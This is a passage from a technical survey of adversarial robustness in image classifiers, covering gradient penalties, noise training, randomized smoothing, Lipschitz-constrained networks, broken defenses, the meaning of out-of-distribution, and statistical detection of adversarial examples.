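Simon-Gabriel and colleagues had already used gradient penalties on CIFAR-10, but earlier attempts on ImageNet had given poor or inconclusive results. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues attribute the difference to the activation function. They replaced the ReLUs in a ResNet-50 with GeLU or SiLU, which are similar but smooth, and trained each version with both methods. They then tested the models with AutoAttack at a perturbation size of 4/255.

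| Activation | Clean, penalty | AutoAttack, penalty | Clean, adversarial | AutoAttack, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.94 | 6.82 | 59.46 | 31.60 |
| GeLU | 60.34 | 30.00 | 59.34 | 32.64 |
| SiLU | 61.84 | 30.58 | 60.58 | 33.40 |

Training has to differentiate a gradient to reduce the penalty. A ReLU network's scores are piecewise linear, so their gradient is constant within each piece and jumps at the borders. Following the penalty's local slope therefore may not reduce the penalty. A smooth activation removes the jumps but isn't enough by itself, since ConvNeXt-Tiny uses GeLU and still scored 0% after natural training.

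This is the most encouraging result so far for CNNs. The GeLU ResNet-50 must be at least as accurate at 1/255 as at 4/255, while ImageNet networks with the frequency penalty had 0% accuracy even at 1/255.

### Does a gradient penalty count as native?

Dividing the training objective by 0.8 gives

$$L(f(x),y)+\frac{1.5\,\varepsilon}{s}\,\lVert\nabla_x L(f(x),y)\rVert_1 .$$

This is the first-order estimate of the loss after an attack with a budget of 1.5ε, or 6/255. Training with the penalty therefore minimises an estimate of the FGSM training loss without generating adversarial images.

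There is therefore a good case for calling the gradient penalty a form of adversarial training. However, the network processes only natural images, as Lukasik and colleagues' definition requires. The ε in the formula is also weaker evidence of adversarial training than it appears, because it only multiplies a weight that the developer has to tune anyway. The choice of norm is stronger evidence, because the ℓ1 norm of the gradient measures the damage that an ℓ∞ attack can do, and a developer who expected ℓ2 attacks would penalise the ℓ2 norm instead.

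The penalty seems to fit the definition's wording better than the definition's purpose, which was to avoid preparing a network for one attack. But it does avoid one kind of overfitting. FGSM training tends to fail unless it adds random noise before computing the attack, and Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found that the penalty did not need this noise.

The same paper includes a method that uses less information about the attack. Adversarially trained networks have their largest gradients along the edges in an image, while naturally trained ones have them in flat regions. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues therefore trained Swin-B to align the gradient of a class score with a map of the image's edges. They measured alignment by cosine similarity, which ignores the gradient's length, so the objective contains neither a perturbation budget nor an attack norm. The network reached 76.80% accuracy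 on clean images and 35.02% under AutoAttack at 4/255.

That is surprising, because redirecting a gradient without shrinking it relative to the margin shouldn't help against small ℓ2 attacks. Perhaps the gradient shrank as a side effect. The result also comes from only one transformer. Related objectives, such as aligning the gradient of the loss, gave no good results. The idea came from inspecting adversarially trained networks, although the training didn't use their images.

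### Training with Gaussian noise

A simpler approach is to add random noise to the training images and keep their labels. Ford and colleagues' results suggest this should help because, when a network misclassifies fewer noisy images, the nearest input it gets wrong tends to be further from the original image.

The effect on the loss is less direct than that of a gradient penalty. If η is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, then

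$$\mathbb{E}\,L(x+\eta)\approx L(x)+\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\sum_i\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial x_i^2}.$$

The gradient term averages to zero because noise is as likely to raise the loss as to lower it, which leaves only the curvature term. In a ReLU network with cross-entropy loss, the curvature within a linear piece comes entirely from the softmax and nearly disappears once the network is confident. Small amounts of noise then penalize the gradient only slightly.

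Reported gains from training with Gaussian noise vary a lot. *Probabilistically robust conformal prediction* (2023) trained a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.125 and raised its accuracy under PGD from 26.71% to 67.80%, while clean accuracy fell from 89.99% to 81.70%. For an ImageNet ResNet-50 with σ = 0.25, PGD accuracy rose from 19.56% to 56.15%, and clean accuracy fell from 75.69% to 68.62%. These attacks must have been mild, since an ordinary ResNet-50 has only 0.07% accuracy under APGD at 1/255, so the gains aren't comparable with the AutoAttack results above. *Self-Progressing Robust Training* (2020) calls the gain from Gaussian noise marginal compared with that from adversarial training.

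*Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing* (2019) also found only a small gain from noise alone, but a large one from noise combined with label smoothing. Smoothing keeps the network from becoming fully confident, which may prevent the curvature term described above from vanishing. The claim of a large gain predates AutoAttack, however, and needs to be retested. Label smoothing alone slightly reduced robustness in those experiments, because the margin shrank along with the gradient. That makes smoothing a less likely explanation for the puzzling 72.49% baseline that Grabinski and colleagues reported for ResNet-18.

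### Randomized smoothing

Noise can also provide a guarantee if the classifier uses it at test time. Randomized smoothing runs a base classifier *f* on many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common answer. Let *p*_A be the probability of the most common class under the noise and *p*_B that of the runner-up. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that no change with an ℓ2 length below

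$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

can alter the smoothed classifier's answer. They also proved that no larger radius is possible if the two probabilities are all that we know about *f*.

The runner-up's probability is at most 1 − *p*_A. *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (2020) uses that upper bound, which simplifies the radius to *R* = σΦ⁻¹(*p*_A). Ford and colleagues used the same formula to estimate the distance to the nearest error, which is an approximation for an ordinary network, but the formula is proven for a smoothed classifier.

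For example, if σ = 0.25 and *p*_A = 0.9, the radius is 0.32, since Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28. Changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 1/255 has an ℓ2 length of 0.22, so the guarantee covers the whole ℓ∞ ball of radius 1/255. On ImageNet, the same change has a length of 1.52, so the guarantee covers only an ℓ∞ ball with about a fifth of that radius.

Nobody can compute *p*_A exactly, so the program estimates it by sampling. If 9,000 of 10,000 noisy copies get the same label, we can be 99.9% confident that *p*_A is at least about 0.89, which gives a radius of 0.31. Even if all 10,000 agree, the lower bound is only 0.9993 and the radius is 0.80. Larger radii need many more samples or a larger σ, but too much noise destroys the information that identifies the class.

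In the best-known result, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% accuracy on ImageNet for ℓ2 changes up to 127/255, or about 0.5. No attack within that radius can push accuracy below 49%, apart from a small chance of sampling error. In ℓ∞ terms, though, the guarantee only covers changes of up to a third of a 1/255 step in each pixel value.

Smoothing works only if the base classifier can cope with noise. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports that one smoothing method certified 12.8% of CIFAR-10 images at an ℓ1 radius of 0.5 when the classifier was trained without noise, and 60.4% when it was trained with noise. The paper's own method reaches 84.3%, but this figure depends on a linear approximation of the network, used to estimate the effect of the noise. The noise can also be removed before classifying. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues do this in *(Certified!!)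 Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022) by putting a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise, in front of an off-the-shelf classifier.

Certifying an image this way is slow. Carlini and colleagues used 10,000 noisy copies for each ImageNet image and 100,000 for each CIFAR-10 image. The guarantee also applies only to the whole voting procedure, so it doesn't cover a single pass through the CNN.

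### Limiting the Lipschitz constant

Smoothing works because it prevents Φ⁻¹(*p*_A) from changing by more than 1/σ per unit of distance. A network can have a similar limit built into its layers. A function is *L*-Lipschitz if its output never changes by more than *L* times the change in its input, and the smallest such *L* is its Lipschitz constant.

Let the vector of class scores be *L*-Lipschitz in the ℓ2 norm. If an attacker moves the image by δ, the scores move by at most *L*‖δ‖₂. The gap between two scores shrinks fastest when one falls and the other rises equally, and then it changes √2 times as much as the vector does. The answer therefore can't change within

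$$R(x)=\frac{m(x)}{\sqrt2\,L},$$

where *m*(*x*) is the margin, the lead of the top class. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, make this the central theorem of their tutorial. Dividing the margin by the gradient at the image gave only an estimate of the distance to an error, because the gradient can change along the way. The Lipschitz constant covers the worst slope anywhere, so the result is a guarantee. With *L* = 1 and a margin of 0.5, the radius is 0.35, or 90/255, and computing it takes one pass through the network.

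Every ordinary CNN has a Lipschitz constant, but for naturally trained networks this formula certifies only a negligible radius. The easy upper bound on the constant is the product of the layers' constants. If each of 20 layers can double a difference, that bound is over a million.

Developers therefore keep every layer's constant at 1 or below, which for a linear layer means no singular value exceeds 1. Brau and colleagues describe three ways to do this: penalise violations, compute the weights from free parameters using a formula that always keeps them within the limit, or restrict each training step to matrices that satisfy it. For convolutions, the second method can treat each spatial frequency separately, as Daniely and Mehalel did in their proof.

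A training penalty alone may not keep a network's Lipschitz constant below its target. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) set a target of 0.032 on CIFAR-10, but 95% of the sampled image pairs exceeded it, and the average ratio of output distance to input distance was 0.081. The paper therefore claims no certified radius.

Training must also produce large margins, since a network with *L* = 1 and tiny margins has a valid certificate, but for a radius too small to be useful. One common loss function penalizes the network whenever the correct class leads by less than √2*L*ε, where ε is the radius the developer wants to certify.

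The table shows certified accuracy in percent at three ℓ2 radii, as reported in *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026). BRONet is a convolutional network that Lai and colleagues published in 2025. Instead of using convolutions, LipNeXt shifts some of its feature maps sideways by one position. "Extra" means training also used images from a diffusion model.

| Dataset | Network | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
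|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| CIFAR-10, extra | BRONet | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
| CIFAR-10, extra | LipNeXt | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | BRONet | 54.3 | 40.2 | 29.1 | 20.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | LipNeXt | 57.4 | 44.1 | 31.9 | 22.2 |
| ImageNet, extra | BRONet | 52.3 | 40.7 | – | – |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt | 57.0 | 41.2 | – | – |

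On CIFAR-10, BRONet, a convolutional network with a built-in limit, is provably more robust to ℓ∞ changes of up to 1/255 than the best network with the frequency penalty or the best of the NAS-Bench-201 networks. Its certified accuracy of 57.2% is for ℓ2 changes of up to 72/255, which include every ℓ∞ change of up to 1/255 (about 55/255 in ℓ2 length at most), so 57.2% is a lower bound on its robust accuracy at 1/255. The other two networks' scores, 53.50% under AutoAttack and 54.02% under APGD, are upper bounds. Comparing the scores directly may therefore understate BRONet's advantage.

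Constraining a network's Lipschitz constant lowers its clean accuracy. BRONet reaches 81.6% on CIFAR-10, compared with more than 90% for ordinary small CNNs. *LiST* (2026) argues that fixing the constant at 1 restricts what a network can express and often keeps it from producing large margins.

On ImageNet, the guarantees fall short of the ℓ2 radius of 1.52 needed to cover a change of one 8-bit step (1/255) in every pixel value. The largest LipNeXt, with two billion parameters, has 41.0% clean accuracy and 22.4% certified accuracy at a radius of 1. The true robust accuracy at 1/255 might still be well above zero, because certificates tend to underestimate robustness, but these figures can't establish that.

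A certificate also assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round their results. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) constructed counterexamples to certificates issued by a formally verified program, and showed that someone who controls a network's weights can obtain false certificates for ordinary test images. To fix this, he bounds the rounding error separately.

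### Front ends modelled on the visual cortex

People aren't fooled by changes of 1/255, so some researchers have copied parts of biological vision. The best-known example, VOneNet (Dapello, Marques and colleagues), replaces a CNN's first layers with a fixed model of V1, the first area of the visual cortex.

*Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (2024) describes the front end, which starts with Gabor filters that respond to stripes of a particular width and orientation. The filters' settings follow distributions that neuroscientists have measured in real neurons. Half of the 512 channels imitate simple cells, which respond only if the stripes are in the right position, and half imitate complex cells, which tolerate small shifts. The front end then adds random noise that grows with the signal, as it does in neurons. Training adjusts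 only the CNN behind this front end.

This could help for two plausible reasons. Fixed filters can't learn to amplify faint patterns, and the noise may work like Gaussian noise in training. The survey *Improving deep learning with prior knowledge and cognitive models* (2024) calls the improvement in adversarial robustness remarkable. It also reports that removing the high-frequency Gabor filters made the network less robust to attacks but more robust to blur, so VOneNet's resistance to attacks evidently doesn't come from ignoring fine detail.

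It is less clear how much the biology itself contributes. *Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness* (2023) replaced the measured distributions of filter settings with uniform ones on Tiny-ImageNet. Robustness to common corruptions fell by a relative 8.72%, but this is only weak evidence about robustness to adversarial attacks.

The noise also makes attack results hard to interpret. The gradient differs on every pass, so an attacker who doesn't average over many passes will underperform. The 2024 version for Tiny-ImageNet leaves the noise out, so it allows a fairer test. Running AutoAttack at 1/255 on that version and on the same CNN with an ordinary first layer would show what the filters contribute.

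### Claims that did not survive stronger attacks

*Ensemble Everything Everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) proposes another biologically inspired design, which makes several noisy copies of an image at different resolutions and feeds them together into a CNN. Small classifiers attached to several layers each produce class scores. A rule called CrossMax rescales these scores and, for each class, takes one of the highest values instead of the average, so that no single layer dominates.

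The claimed robustness was unusually high for a network without adversarial training. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) trained the design with its published code, measured 61.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at 8/255, and then strengthened the attack in stages.

| Attack at 8/255 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
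| None | 88.9 | 64.1 |
| AutoAttack | 61.8 | 47.9 |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0 | 34.6 |
| + computed on a copy without CrossMax | 32.6 | 22.2 |
| + gradients averaged over the randomness | 27.5 | 19.5 |
| + more steps and another loss | 11.3 | 13.8 |
| Best of this attack and an adapted APGD | 10.9 | 13.6 |

Most of the apparent robustness was gradient masking. CrossMax and the random copies made the loss so jagged that its gradient gave little information about where the nearest adversarial example was. Zhang and colleagues also ran a test that needs no new attack. They retrained the last layer so that every image was certain to have an adversarial example nearby, and the original evaluation found one only 60% of the time.

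Some robustness may remain. Ordinary networks usually score zero at 8/255, and 13.6% on CIFAR-100 is well above the 1% expected from guessing. But the test used only 100 images, and a better attack could lower the score further. Fort also found that the first version of the re-evaluation mistakenly allowed perturbations larger than the stated budget.

One argument for the design was that its gradients looked meaningful to people, as those of adversarially trained networks do. The re-evaluation shows that such gradients don't prove robustness. This is also a reason for some caution about the edge-alignment result, although that network has no randomness that could make AutoAttack less reliable.

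Researchers also hoped that neural ODEs would be more robust. An ordinary residual network adds a correction to its features at each layer. A neural ODE replaces the layers with a differential equation for the features *h*, d*h*/d*t* = *f*(*h*, *t*), and a numerical solver computes their final values. If the equation is stable, nearby starting points stay close, so a small change to the image should change the final features only slightly.

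The measured robustness of these networks depends on the attack. *Adversarial Robustness of Stabilized NeuralODEs Might be from Obfuscated Gradients* (2020) found that a naturally trained stabilized neural ODE resisted PGD but not SPSA, an attack that estimates gradients from the network's outputs alone. This is a sign of gradient masking. The ODE solver probably causes it, because its adaptive step sizes distort the gradients. Stability could still improve robustness in principle, but high accuracy under PGD isn't evidence that it does.

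### What each method assumes about the attack

Native robustness is supposed to work without knowledge of the attack. Galloway, Taylor and Moussa (2018), in *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence*, illustrate why that matters by testing Mądry and colleagues' PGD-trained networks on images in which every pixel was made lighter or darker by the same amount. When the shift was large enough, the networks did worse than undefended ones, even though people could still read the digits easily. They argue that adversarial training assumes the attacker will use the kind of perturbation the network was trained on.

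None of the methods in this section assumes a particular search procedure, such as PGD, but most assume something about the size and shape of the perturbation. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), the documentation of a software library, describes independence from the search procedure as an important advantage of Gaussian noise.

| Method | What the developer chooses | What that assumes about the attack |
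|---|---|---|
| Gradient penalty | Norm and weight | Norm, and roughly the budget |
| Gaussian noise | σ | Rough size; ℓ2 norm for the certificate |
| Lipschitz limit | Norm and target margin | Norm, and roughly the budget |
| Edge alignment | Edge filter | Nothing explicit |
| V1 front end | Filters and noise based on neurons | Nothing explicit |

The Lipschitz networks are trained with a particular perturbation size in mind. Hu and colleagues trained two separate ImageNet models, one for each radius they wanted to certify, and set the maximum training radius to 1.5 times the test radius. In smoothing, the noise distribution similarly determines which perturbations the guarantee covers. Gaussian noise gives ℓ2 guarantees, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that other distributions certify other shapes.

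Some reliance on a norm and budget is unavoidable, because Lukasik and colleagues' definition of native robustness refers to attacks with a very small budget. Choosing a norm and a rough scale also commits the developer to much less than choosing an attack does, and a certificate holds against every attack within its radius, including those not yet invented. All five methods qualify if native robustness only rules out training on attacks, but only edge alignment and the V1 front end qualify if it also rules out designing for a particular norm and budget. Edge alignment kept 35.02% accuracy on ImageNet at a budget of 4/255, compared with 51.58% for the gradient penalty on the same network.

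## In what sense is an adversarial example out-of-distribution?

An adversarial example is out-of-distribution in the sense that the process that supplied the training images did not produce it. This holds for every naturally trained network, robust or not. People also use "out-of-distribution" to mean that an image is improbable, that it lies far from natural images, or that a collection of such images can be distinguished from ordinary photographs. None of these follows from the first sense, and each needs its own evidence.

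### Four senses of the term

Farquhar and Gal (2022), in *What 'Out-of-Distribution' Is and Is Not*, warn that researchers use the term ambiguously and may believe they have made more progress than they have. Four senses matter for adversarial examples:

- Origin: the process that generated the training data did not generate this image.
- Density: that process gives images like this one a low probability density.
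- Manifold: the image lies away from the data manifold, a lower-dimensional surface near which researchers assume natural images lie.
- Population: a collection of such images differs statistically from a collection of natural ones.

*Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2021) defines "out-of-distribution" by the process that produced the data, and its examples include images from a malicious user. An image's origin can't always be determined from its pixels. If an image generator reproduced the natural distribution perfectly, its images would have a different origin from photographs but would pass every other test for being in-distribution.

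An image can also have a natural origin and a low density, as when a camera takes a very odd photograph. High density doesn't make an image typical either. If the training data were pure Gaussian noise with 3,072 values, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the all-zero image would have the highest density, about 10⁶⁶⁷ times that of a typical sample. But nearly all samples would have a length close to 55, so an image near zero would practically never occur.

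Defining out-of-distribution as off the manifold requires a tolerance, because even real photographs don't lie exactly on a smooth surface. *GeoDetect* (2026), which studies attacks on models that link images with text, assumes that clean data lie within a distance α of the manifold and counts data as off-manifold beyond a larger distance γ. The choice matters a lot when the perturbation budget is small. Rounding a CIFAR-10 image to 8 bits typically moves it a Euclidean distance of about 0.06, while changing every value by 1/255 moves it 0.22. A tolerance that easily covers rounding and camera noise might also cover an attack of that size.

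The manifold of natural images seems to have few dimensions. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) estimated about 10 dimensions for a CIFAR-10 class by one method and about 20 by another, although the second method tends to underestimate. If 20 were right, a random direction in the 3,072-dimensional pixel space would have only about 8% of its length along the manifold, so almost any random change to an image would lead off it. But an attacker's direction isn't random and might follow the manifold more closely.

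The population sense applies to collections of images rather than single images. *Explanation Shift* (2023) defines a new dataset as out-of-distribution if its inputs come from a different distribution than the training inputs. A single toss of a coin that lands heads 51% of the time looks no different from a toss of a fair coin, but 100,000 tosses would almost certainly reveal the bias. Similarly, adversarial examples could each be unremarkable and still differ from the training images as a group.

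Under another common usage, adversarial examples aren't out-of-distribution. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) says that for most tasks the term should refer to labels, so only images of new classes qualify. An adversarially perturbed image of a cat still shows a cat, and according to the survey, classifiers should cope with changes that leave the class intact. *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out of Distribution Detection* (Mukhoti, 2023) has a category that fits adversarial examples better, called "distribution shift", in which the distribution of images changes but the correct label for any given image does not.

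### The argument for natively robust models

Lukasik and colleagues say that an attack used in adversarial training intuitively becomes in-domain for the model. That suggests the following argument for their claim about natively robust models:

1. The training images come from a natural distribution *P*.
2. An attack turns a natural image *x* into *x* + δ(*x*), where the change δ depends on the network.
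3. Native training, for example with a frequency penalty, produces a different network but adds no attacked images to the training data.
4. Attacks on the new network therefore still produce images from a process that played no part in training.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guerin et al., 2022), which studies programs that monitor a classifier for unreliable inputs, uses "out-of-distribution" in the origin sense. Whether an input is out-of-distribution depends only on the task and the training data, not on the classifier. Under this definition, improving the classifier can change which images an attacker produces, but not whether a given image is in the distribution.

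But the argument doesn't depend on the network's robustness, so it applies equally to the most fragile network. (A network that resisted every attack within the budget would have no adversarial examples to which the claim could apply.) The argument also doesn't show how improbable the attacked images are or how far they lie from the manifold.

Measured accuracies give a partial answer for the population sense. On CIFAR-10, the plain ResNet-20 misclassifies 8.71% of natural test images and 89.22% of images attacked with AutoAttack at 1/255. If the attack never changes what an image really shows, the two populations must differ, and someone who knew the correct labels could tell them apart. With the frequency penalty, the error rates are 9.46% and 70.86%. The gap shrinks from about 81 to 61 points, so greater robustness weakens this proof.

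The proof doesn't show that a program without the correct labels could separate the populations, which only detection experiments can establish. It also doesn't show that any single attacked image is unnatural. Even if every attacked image that fools the network resembled its ordinary mistakes, the populations would still differ because such mistakes are rare among natural images.

### A two-dimensional example

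If an "image" has only two values, we can compute density and distance exactly. Let *x*₁ be 1 for the positive class and −1 for the negative class. Let *x*₂ be Gaussian noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.01, regardless of class. The data lie on two vertical lines, close to (1, 0) and (−1, 0).

Consider classifiers of the form sign(*x*₁ + *k*·*x*₂). The ideal choice is *k* = 0, but a larger *k* hardly matters for clean accuracy as long as the noise is small. From the centre of the positive class, (1, 0), the shortest change that reaches the decision boundary has the length

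$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+k^2}},$$

of which *k*/(1 + *k*²) is along *x*₂. The table shows three cases. The last column compares the density of *x*₂ at the boundary point with its density at the centre.

| Classifier | Clean error | Shortest change | Change in *x*₂, in standard deviations | Relative density of *x*₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sign(*x*₁ + 50*x*₂) | 2.3% | 0.02 | 2 | 0.14 |
| sign(*x*₁ + 20*x*₂) | 3 in 10 million | 0.05 | 5 | 4 in a million |
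| sign(*x*₁ + 2*x*₂) | practically 0 | 0.45 | 40 | about 10⁻³⁴⁷ |

The classifiers with *k* = 20 and *k* = 2 both have nearly perfect clean accuracy, but the one with *k* = 2 withstands changes about nine times as large. Its adversarial examples also lie much further from the data, with *x*₂ moved by 40 standard deviations instead of 5. Greater robustness can therefore make the remaining adversarial examples more out-of-distribution.

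The boundary can't pass close to most of the data without causing errors on clean inputs. With *k* = 50, natural noise alone crosses the boundary 2.3% of the time, and an adversarial example needs only a fairly ordinary value of *x*₂.

The example also shows how the density and manifold senses differ. An attacker can fool the classifier with *k* = 20 by leaving *x*₁ unchanged and lowering *x*₂ by just over 0.05. The resulting point lies exactly on the line that contains the positive class, so it is on the manifold, but its density is extremely low.

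The pattern doesn't hold for every value of *k*. With *k* = 0, the shortest change moves *x*₁ by 1 and leaves *x*₂ unchanged, so *x*₂ looks normal. The changed point is still far from the data, halfway between the classes. A change of 2 would reach the centre of the negative class, but that point would belong to that class, so it wouldn't be an adversarial example.

Real networks are also far less accurate than the classifiers with *k* = 20 and *k* = 2. If each class is Gaussian and the classifier is linear, the boundary is Φ⁻¹(accuracy) standard deviations from the class centre, in the direction where that number is smallest. ResNet-20's clean accuracy of 91.29% would put the boundary only 1.4 standard deviations away, so accuracy at that level doesn't require adversarial examples to be improbable.

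### Do real networks follow this pattern?

There is some evidence that attacks exploit directions like *x*₂, in which natural data hardly vary. *GeoDetect* examined a convolutional version of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. CLIP converts each image into an embedding, a list of numbers representing its content. The embeddings of attacked images had a larger share of their magnitude in directions where clean embeddings have little.

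The accompanying theory derives an optimal adversarial embedding that multiplies each component by

$$\frac{\lambda}{s+\lambda},$$

where *s* is the variance of clean data in that direction and λ is a positive constant. This shrinks the components that normally vary a lot and leaves the quiet ones almost unchanged, so the quiet directions end up with a larger share. But the result concerns embeddings. A tiny change to an image can move its embedding a long way, so an off-manifold embedding doesn't prove that the image itself is far from natural images.

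An adversarial region can also be large and still contain almost no natural data. In the two-dimensional example, the classifier with *k* = 20 misclassifies positive points in half of the plane, but natural positive points almost never fall there. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues found something similar in CIFAR-10 networks (*The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, 2026). For 100 correctly classified test images, they searched for the nearest decision boundary, then for the nearest one in a perpendicular direction, and so on.

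In a naturally trained network, the changes were still hard to see after 50 such directions. Random combinations of these directions usually reached a boundary at a similar distance, although many went outside the permitted range of pixel values and were excluded from the measurement. Paiton and colleagues take this as evidence against the older idea that adversarial examples are isolated points. They measured only distances to boundaries, so the adversarial regions could be large and still have a low density of natural images.

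Salvatore and colleagues started from random noise and adjusted it until a network gave a chosen class a probability above 0.9. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, the resulting images still looked like noise and spread over about 3,060 of the 3,072 input dimensions. Across 18 networks, more robust ones generally required larger adjustments, with the average squared distance from the starting noise rising from close to zero to about 600.

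This fits the two-dimensional example, with some reservations. The most robust of these networks are robust because of adversarial training, so the comparison may not hold for naturally trained networks. The two measurements also aren't independent, because if a network becomes confident after a tiny adjustment, the final images are still almost random noise, which spreads over nearly every dimension.

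For the most robust networks, some of the final images were recognisable as horses, dogs or deer. An attacker who has to change an image that much may produce one that resembles another class. So the trend towards stranger adversarial examples can't continue indefinitely, just as it stops in the two-dimensional example when *k* gets close to zero.

### Why an unusual image need not cause an error

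Whether a change to an image causes a classifier to make a mistake depends more on the direction of the change than on how unusual the result is. A classifier labels every image, however strange, and is wrong only if the image falls on the wrong side of a decision boundary. In the two-dimensional example with *k* = 20, raising *x*₂ by 0.4 moves a positive point 40 standard deviations from the centre of its class, but it also raises the score from 1 to 9, so the answer stays correct. Lowering *x*₂ by slightly more than 0.05 makes the answer wrong.

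Ordinary image damage shows the same thing. The plain ResNet-20 classified about two thirds of the images in CIFAR-10-C correctly, although it never trained on that kind of damage. It did far worse under AutoAttack at 1/255. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020) notes that networks also withstand random noise much better than attacks. In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026), Borji added noise to CIFAR-10 images that was more than ten times as long as the largest change allowed at 1/255. VGG-11, an older CNN, still classified 54% of them correctly, down from 93% without the noise.

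Researchers have also reversed the usual attack, changing an image as much as possible while keeping the network's prediction the same. In *A New Type of Adversarial Examples*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) repeatedly moved ImageNet pictures in the direction that lowers the loss for the correct class. With a nominal change of 80/255 per value, the results looked like noise and scored below 0.01 against the originals on a standard similarity scale where identical images score 1.

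Even so, the attacked network assigned the original label to between 43.5% and 94.4% of these images, depending on the network and the version of the method. Other networks did so for less than 4%. The altered images evidently contain patterns specific to one network rather than information about the object that any good classifier could use.

Borji tested people on such images. He altered CIFAR-10 pictures with perturbations of L2 norm up to 16, more than 70 times the largest norm possible when each pixel value can change by at most 1/255. A ResNet-18 kept its original label for essentially all of them, with confidence close to 1. Five volunteers recognised 85% of the unaltered pictures but only 8% of the most heavily altered ones, for which they usually chose "cannot tell". The pilot was small, with only 12 judgements at the highest perturbation level, but the drop is too large to be due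 to chance.

The experiments show that an image can be very far from the training data without its predicted label changing. Borji treats the unchanged label as a failure. Calling it correct would be misleading, because nobody can see what the altered images show. An adversarially trained ResNet-18, which had some resistance to small attacks (45% accuracy under PGD), also kept its original prediction on all the altered images.

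Whether the same images are judged out-of-distribution depends heavily on what the detector measures. A detector that compared the network's internal features with those of clean images flagged all of them, even at a length of 1. Two detectors based on the network's class scores flagged none. When Borji added the feature distance to the attack's objective, the first detector also flagged none, although the images were still about as far from the originals and kept their labels at least 99% of the time. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) criticises the popular practice of using a classifier's uncertainty, class scores or features to infer that an input is out-of-distribution.

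Guerin et al. argue that a monitoring program should be judged by how many wrong predictions it discards, not by how well it recognises out-of-distribution inputs. The same distinction applies to the remark about natively robust models. Training without attacked images leaves those images outside the training distribution, but this alone can't explain why a network misclassifies them, because the attacker also searches the unfamiliar images near a photograph for one that the network gets wrong.

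## Can adversarial examples be told apart from natural data?

Simple programs can distinguish adversarial examples from natural images almost perfectly at a budget of 8/255, but not at 1/255. At the smaller budget, a program that inspected the network's internal activations still did much better than guessing, though with many false alarms. One given only the pixels did no better than guessing on ImageNet images. Most of the evidence that adversarial examples differ from natural images comes from budgets of 8/255 or more, so it is weak evidence about the tiny attacks that matter for native robustness.

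### Comparing groups of images

A two-sample test compares two groups of images and checks whether they differ more than chance would explain if both came from the same distribution. Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, used a measure called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

$$\mathrm{MMD}=\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}f(x_i)-\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}f(z_j)\Big).$$

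Here *x* and *z* are the images in the two groups, and *F* is a family of smooth functions. The MMD is the largest difference between a function's average values on the two groups, over all functions in *F*. If both groups come from the same distribution, every function has about the same average on each, so the MMD is small. The test resamples the images 10,000 times to estimate how large the MMD gets by chance.

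Grosse and colleagues ran each test 200 times and counted an attack as confidently detected only if all 200 runs found a difference. For FGSM images made from MNIST digits, groups of 50 images were enough. For an attack that changed about 16 pixels per image, the test needed groups of 100. For an attack that changed only one pixel and targeted a decision tree, a much simpler classifier, the test failed even with 500 images. The test found no difference for clean test images about 95% of the time, as expected with a 5% significance threshold.

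These budgets are very large. The FGSM images had a budget of 0.275, or about 70/255. At 0.07, about 18/255, the MMD was 0.281, compared with 0.105 for unmodified test images. Mirrored digits were even more unusual by this measure, with an MMD of 0.306. The other data were medical measurements and Android app features, so the study has no results for colour photographs.

Grosse and colleagues also argue that the two distributions must differ, because the classifier would otherwise label adversarial examples correctly. Some tests are guaranteed to detect any difference if the groups of images are large enough. The useful measurement is therefore the number of images a test needs, which should rise as the perturbation budget shrinks.

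A better choice of functions can reduce it. *One Stone, Two Birds* (2025) adjusts the kernel, the similarity measure that determines the family *F*, to make the test as sensitive as possible to the difference between clean and attacked images. It then trains a denoiser to shrink that difference while keeping the classification correct. The method needs attacked images for training, so it tunes the test to attacks the developer already has.

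### The likelihood of a single image

A two-sample test doesn't identify which images in a group are adversarial. Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017), in *PixelDefend*, tested single images by estimating their probability with PixelCNN, a generative model that predicts each colour value from the ones before it:

$$p(x)=\prod_i p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}).$$

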